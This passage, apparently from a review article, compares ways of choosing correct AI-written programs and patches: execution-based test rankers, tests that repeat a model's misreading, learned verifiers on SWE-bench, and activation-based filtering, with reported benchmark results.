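These figures can't be compared directly with the accuracy of probes such as OPENIA. OPENIA's accuracy is the share of individual programs it classified correctly, while speculyzer's 85.7% is the share of problems where the best of 100 programs was right. The programs also came from different models, and choosing a correct program is easier when more of the candidates are correct. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same task with the same programs.

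### Can one network vouch for another?

Li and colleagues object to learned rankers because one inscrutable network can't guarantee another. This objection applies partly to their own system, because its final score is also a learned prediction, although a regression on a few named measurements is far easier to inspect than a neural network. A more serious problem is that Codex wrote both the programs and the checks.

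Running the program establishes that it returns [1, 4, 12, 20] for that input, which a second network could only predict. But speculyzer still relies on Codex's interpretation of the request to judge whether the user wanted that output. If Codex misinterprets the request, the user can correct the mistake only by reading the check and noticing that it tests for the wrong thing.

To find out whether the checks help people, Li and colleagues showed 22 programmers, mostly computer science students, eight programs each. For each program, participants rated three checks from 1 to 7 on how well they helped in judging whether the program was correct. They preferred the top-ranked check to a random one, and a random one to the bottom-ranked. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.14 standard deviations. If ratings were normally distributed, a rating from the higher-rated group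 would beat one from the other group about 54% of the time. The study measured how useful the checks seemed, not whether people caught more faulty programs with them.

Li and colleagues accept that their approach can't match the trust that comes from a formal specification written by a person.

Other rankers give a network the execution results directly. *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (2025) describes LEVER, which trains a verifier on the English request, the program and the result of running it. The verifier doesn't need a test with a known answer. For example, if a program that should compute an average age returns −3, the output alone is a reason to reject it. The verifier's judgement is still learned, but it is based partly on how the program actually behaved.

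### When the tests repeat the program's mistake

One HumanEval problem asks for a list to be sorted in ascending order if "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. This means adding the first and last numbers, so for [2, 3, 1] the sum is 3 and the correct answer is [1, 2, 3]. If a model misreads the problem and writes a program that adds up the whole list, the program gets 6 and returns [3, 2, 1]. If the model makes the same mistake when writing a test, the test will require [3, 2, 1], and a correct program will fail it while the wrong one passes. Chen and colleagues call such tests toxic. In their experiment with the smaller Codex model, programs with this mistake ranked first.

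For 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, that model wrote a correct program, but CodeT did not rank it first. Chen and colleagues examined these cases by hand and attributed about a fifth to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missed corner cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

More tests help little in such cases. Suppose 400 of 1,000 programs are correct, and a test passes 98% of the correct programs and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 392 correct and 180 wrong programs pass, so a program that passes has a 69% chance of being correct. How much a second test helps depends on how its errors relate to those of the first.

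| Second test, also passed | Correct programs left | Wrong programs left | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 384 | 54 | 88% |
| Misses 90% of the wrong programs that the first missed | 384 | 162 | 70% |
| Repeats the first test's mistake exactly | 392 | 180 | 69% |

CodeT assumes that a model samples its programs and tests independently. CodeT and Speculyzer both use separate prompts for programs and tests, but a model that misunderstands a request can misunderstand it in every prompt. Speculyzer's regression can estimate how strongly a high pass rate predicts correctness on average, but it can't identify the problems where the tests and programs share a misreading, because the pass rate and the agreement between programs are high there too.

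In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured a related effect in five more recent models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty programs that the models had written and asked the models to write tests for them. A test counted as detecting the fault only if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed. The tests detected about 25% of the faults when the models wrote them from the task description alone, but about 14% when the models wrote them in the same conversation, after the faulty code.

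The models seem to have relied on the code to determine what the program should do. Adding the task description to the code improved detection by only 1.9 points on average. Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency when models wrote formal specifications for faulty C programs. Asking the models to reason first or to check their tests afterwards did not remove the effect. With such a checking step, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly 80% more tests than from the description alone, yet detected fewer faults. Tests written from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less often than some of the others, so their advantage probably came from having the right expected outputs.

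CodeT and speculyzer avoid this problem because their models write the tests without seeing a program. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, tests written that way still missed three quarters of the faults. They had deliberately kept faults that few of the benchmark's tests expose, so the share would be lower for ordinary bugs. The experiment also can't separate faults that were hard to trigger from faults that came from a misreading.

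A different model could write the tests. When Chen and colleagues gave a weaker model, CodeGen, tests from the larger Codex model, its HumanEval score rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Codex's tests were also better in general, so this doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a different model. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses CodeT's idea by using agreement with candidate programs to discard invalid tests. That should remove isolated errors, but a test that shares a misreading with most of the programs would still agree with them.

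### Tests and learned verifiers on the same patches

Repairing real software is much harder than solving the short problems in HumanEval, and an agent may read dozens of files before it writes a patch. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared program checks with learned predictors on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair problems checked by people. Its 32-billion-parameter agent made 26 attempts at each problem.

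The test-based score used new tests that a second model wrote after exploring the project. A patch scored one point for each new test it passed, but scored zero if other patches did better on the project's existing tests. The learned score was a 14-billion-parameter model's probability of answering YES instead of NO after reading the problem, the patch and the agent's entire run.

| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
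|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Learned verifier | 42.8% |
| Learned verifier and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Learned verifier, existing tests and new tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

The combination adds the two scores, after discarding patches that the verifier ranks low. Since the test score is a whole number and the verifier's score lies between 0 and 1, the verifier mostly breaks ties. Suppose four patches pass the existing tests equally well, and the system keeps the verifier's top three:

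| Patch | New tests passed | Verifier's score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.30 | 8.30 |
| B | 8 | 0.80 | 8.80 |
| C | 7 | 0.95 | 7.95 |
| D | 9 | 0.02 | discarded |

The tests alone would choose D and the verifier alone would choose C, but the combination chooses B. Ties are common in practice. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. Discarding low-ranked patches also limits the damage from toxic tests, which were rare overall but made up to 10% of the tests for some problems. Without discarding these patches, the combination solved 49.8% of problems.

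Jain and colleagues worry that the verifier relies on the agent's commentary, such as a claim that the fix works. In one wrong run, the verifier's attention was concentrated on such claims. Training a verifier on the patch alone lowered the score from 42.8% to 37.6%, but removing only the agent's thoughts lowered it to 41.4%. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the commands and their output, which can include the results of tests the agent ran. The learned verifier reads evidence from execution, much as LEVER does, although it doesn't run anything itself.

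### Better verifiers and stronger agents

By the end of 2025, a learned verifier was performing much better than generated tests. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier with 30 billion parameters and compared it with earlier methods on the same 32 attempts per problem. The agents were two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, and the benchmark was again SWE-bench Verified.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
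|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Tests, Agentless | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| Tests, DeepSWE | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| Learned verifier, DeepSWE | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| Learned verifier, SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

For the stronger agent, the generated tests barely helped or did harm. This result covers only two test writers, both older than SWE-RM, and a better one might help more. Shum and colleagues didn't try combining SWE-RM with tests to choose patches, so their comparison doesn't contradict the gain that Jain and colleagues got from combining tests with a learned predictor.

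SWE-RM's advantage came partly from its long context window. With a 16,000-token window, it could score only 0.5% of the runs, and the system solved 66.8% of problems. An otherwise similar version with a 256,000-token window could score every run, and the system solved 74.4%. SWE-RM's scores still depend on tests, because Shum and colleagues labelled its training runs by executing the tests that came with each problem.

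They combined the tests with the verifier's score when training a new agent. A patch that passed the tests received a reward of 1 plus the verifier's score, a finished patch that failed received only the score, and an unfinished attempt received the score minus 0.5. A passing patch therefore never received less than a failing one, but the agent still got some guidance when all its attempts failed. The trained agent solved 54.8% of problems, compared with 51.8% when the reward came only from the tests. The combined reward also gave the best results on all four other benchmarks they tried.

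A verifier that chooses patches well may still be a poor source of rewards, because choosing only requires ranking the best patch first, while rewards must be accurate for the other patches too. Two early versions improved the choice of patches by almost the same amount (4.7 and 4.5 points), but their AUROCs differed by 0.095 and one had three times the calibration error of the other. Training went smoothly with the better version and collapsed with the other.

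Some newer verifiers imitate more of what a tester does. The one in *SWE-World* (2026) predicts a full test report without running the tests, so the report may differ from what the tests would show. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised an agent's score from 55.0% to 68.2%, compared with 59.4% for the verifier of Jain and colleagues. *Dockerless* (2026) lets the verifier explore the project with tools before it gives a verdict.

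### Using activations to decide what to test

Verifying code can take as much computation as writing it. In a common workflow for the open agent DeepSWE-Preview, a learned verifier reads all 16 attempts and selects eight for testing, and its scores later determine the final choice. The reading takes about 830,000 tokens per problem, nearly as many as the attempts themselves. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the initial reading of all 16 attempts with a filter on hidden activations the agent had already computed.

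At each step of a run, LatentSift averages the final-layer activations separately for the agent's reasoning, its commands and the output it received. It then finds the nearest stored activations from successful and unsuccessful training runs:

margin = distance to nearest unsuccessful − distance to nearest successful

A positive margin means the step looks more like part of a successful run. Later steps count for more, and a run needs good margins in all three categories to rank highly. LatentSift averages this ranking with one from a trained linear scorer and passes the top half of the runs on to the tests, and the learned verifier then reads only those runs.

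This cut the tokens spent on verification by 62%, and the share of problems solved rose from 59.3% to 60.1%, or by four problems in 500. Keeping a correct attempt is easy, though. When at least one of the 16 attempts was correct, LatentSift kept a correct one 97.7% of the time, but keeping half at random would have done so 93.2% of the time. For the agent of Jain and colleagues, keeping the runs with the fewest steps solved 47.6% of problems, compared with 47.7% for LatentSift. This simple rule did worse than LatentSift for DeepSWE-Preview, at 58.4%, so the activations were useful there.

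Verifiers have less room to improve recent agents. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) chose among one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. These models solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on average, and perfect selection would have raised this to 84.4%. The verifier reached 78.2%, which is a quarter of the possible improvement and only 1.4 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 alone. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compares alternative actions earlier, while the agent works. Checking 3.4% of the steps raised MiniMax-M2.7 from 75.5% to 77.2% and increased the cost by 9%. Checking every step cost much more and brought no consistent gain.
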